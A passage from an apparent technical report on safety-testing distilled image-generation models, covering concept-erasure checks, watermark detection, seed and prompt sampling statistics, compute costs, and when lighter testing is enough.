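|---|---|---|
| Test the exact weights that will ship | A student that is less safe than its teacher | 1.3 hours for 5,000 images |
| Use the default and the lowest supported step count | Unsafe output that rises as steps fall, as in the erased FLUX Dev | 1.3 hours or less for each extra setting |
| Try every sampler on offer | Safety guidance that never starts, or fresh noise that destroys a watermark | 1.3 hours per sampler |
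| Use the decoder that will ship | A smaller decoder that leaves out the watermark | 8 minutes for 500 images |
| Run five seeds per prompt | Prompts that give an unsafe picture on a second or third try | Five times as many images |
| Run the unprotected student | Erasure that removes less than it seems to | 1.3 hours |
| Run the erased teacher | Protection that weakened on the way to the student | 21 hours |
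| Repeat watermark detection | Marks that the detector can no longer read | 1 hour for 4,000 images |
| Have people label a sample | A detector that misjudges the student's pictures | 3 hours per person for 2,000 images |
| Fine-tune briefly on harmless pictures, for open weights | An erased concept that comes back | Minutes for small models, longer for large ones |

The tester should merge any adapters and compress the weights before the first check, then record the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. Anyone who downloads the model can then confirm that the published results apply to their file.

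The tester needs to compare the new model with both an unprotected student and the erased teacher. The first comparison shows how much the erasure removed, and the second shows whether the new model is less safe than the one it replaces. The tester should also score the quality of harmless pictures.

Using five seeds per prompt is an inefficient way to measure the average rate of unsafe images, because images from the same prompt tend to be safe or unsafe together. For Turbo, 32.3% of images were flagged, and 58.7% of prompts had at least one flagged image. If the risk per prompt follows a beta distribution, these rates imply a correlation of about 0.45 between two images from the same prompt. At that correlation, 5,000 images from 1,000 prompts measure the average about as precisely as 1,800 images from separate prompts. For a student with low diversity, such as Z-Image-Turbo, extra prompts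 probably improve the estimate more than extra seeds do.

The watermark test needs both marked and unmarked pictures, because a detector that flagged every picture would find every mark. If 3,000 unmarked pictures from the student produce no false alarms, the tester can be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below about one in 1,000. The remaining 1,000 pictures in the estimate carry the mark, and the tester can crop, blur and compress copies of them with little extra computation.

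Testing one protected student, including both comparisons and the watermark test, takes about 25 A100-hours, or $50 if the chip rents for $2 an hour. Running the teacher takes more than four fifths of that time, but its results can be reused for every later student. Patel and colleagues cite 2,600 A100-hours for one distribution-matching run, so a company that distils this way should be able to afford the tests. People's time costs more than the computing, especially when they have to label explicit images.

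### When lighter testing is enough

A company that keeps the student on its own servers can reasonably do less testing, because its filter checks every finished picture and users can't switch the filter off or fine-tune the model. The company needs to know how many unsafe pictures get past the filter, so it can test the whole service and skip the erased teacher and the fine-tuning check. It should still check the filter against a hand-labelled sample of the student's pictures and reconsider its request limits for the faster model.

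The better argument for testing open weights only lightly is that an unprotected version is often already public. Host-side filters are a weak argument because they are optional for open weights. Careful tests of a Turbo model with concepts erased would not stop anyone from downloading the original, but they would help businesses, the most likely users of the erased model, choose which version to build on.

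For hobbyists who publish adapters, 25 hours of testing could take longer than training, and most would skip it. A smaller test, with one image for each of 1,000 explicit prompts, takes about 16 minutes on a model as fast as Turbo. If the teacher's developer published its prompts and the teacher's unsafe rate, the adapter's maker could compare the adapter's rate with the teacher's without running the teacher. With 1,000 images from each model, the standard error of the difference would be about two percentage points, small enough to detect both nudity gaps that Ziv and Sharif found.
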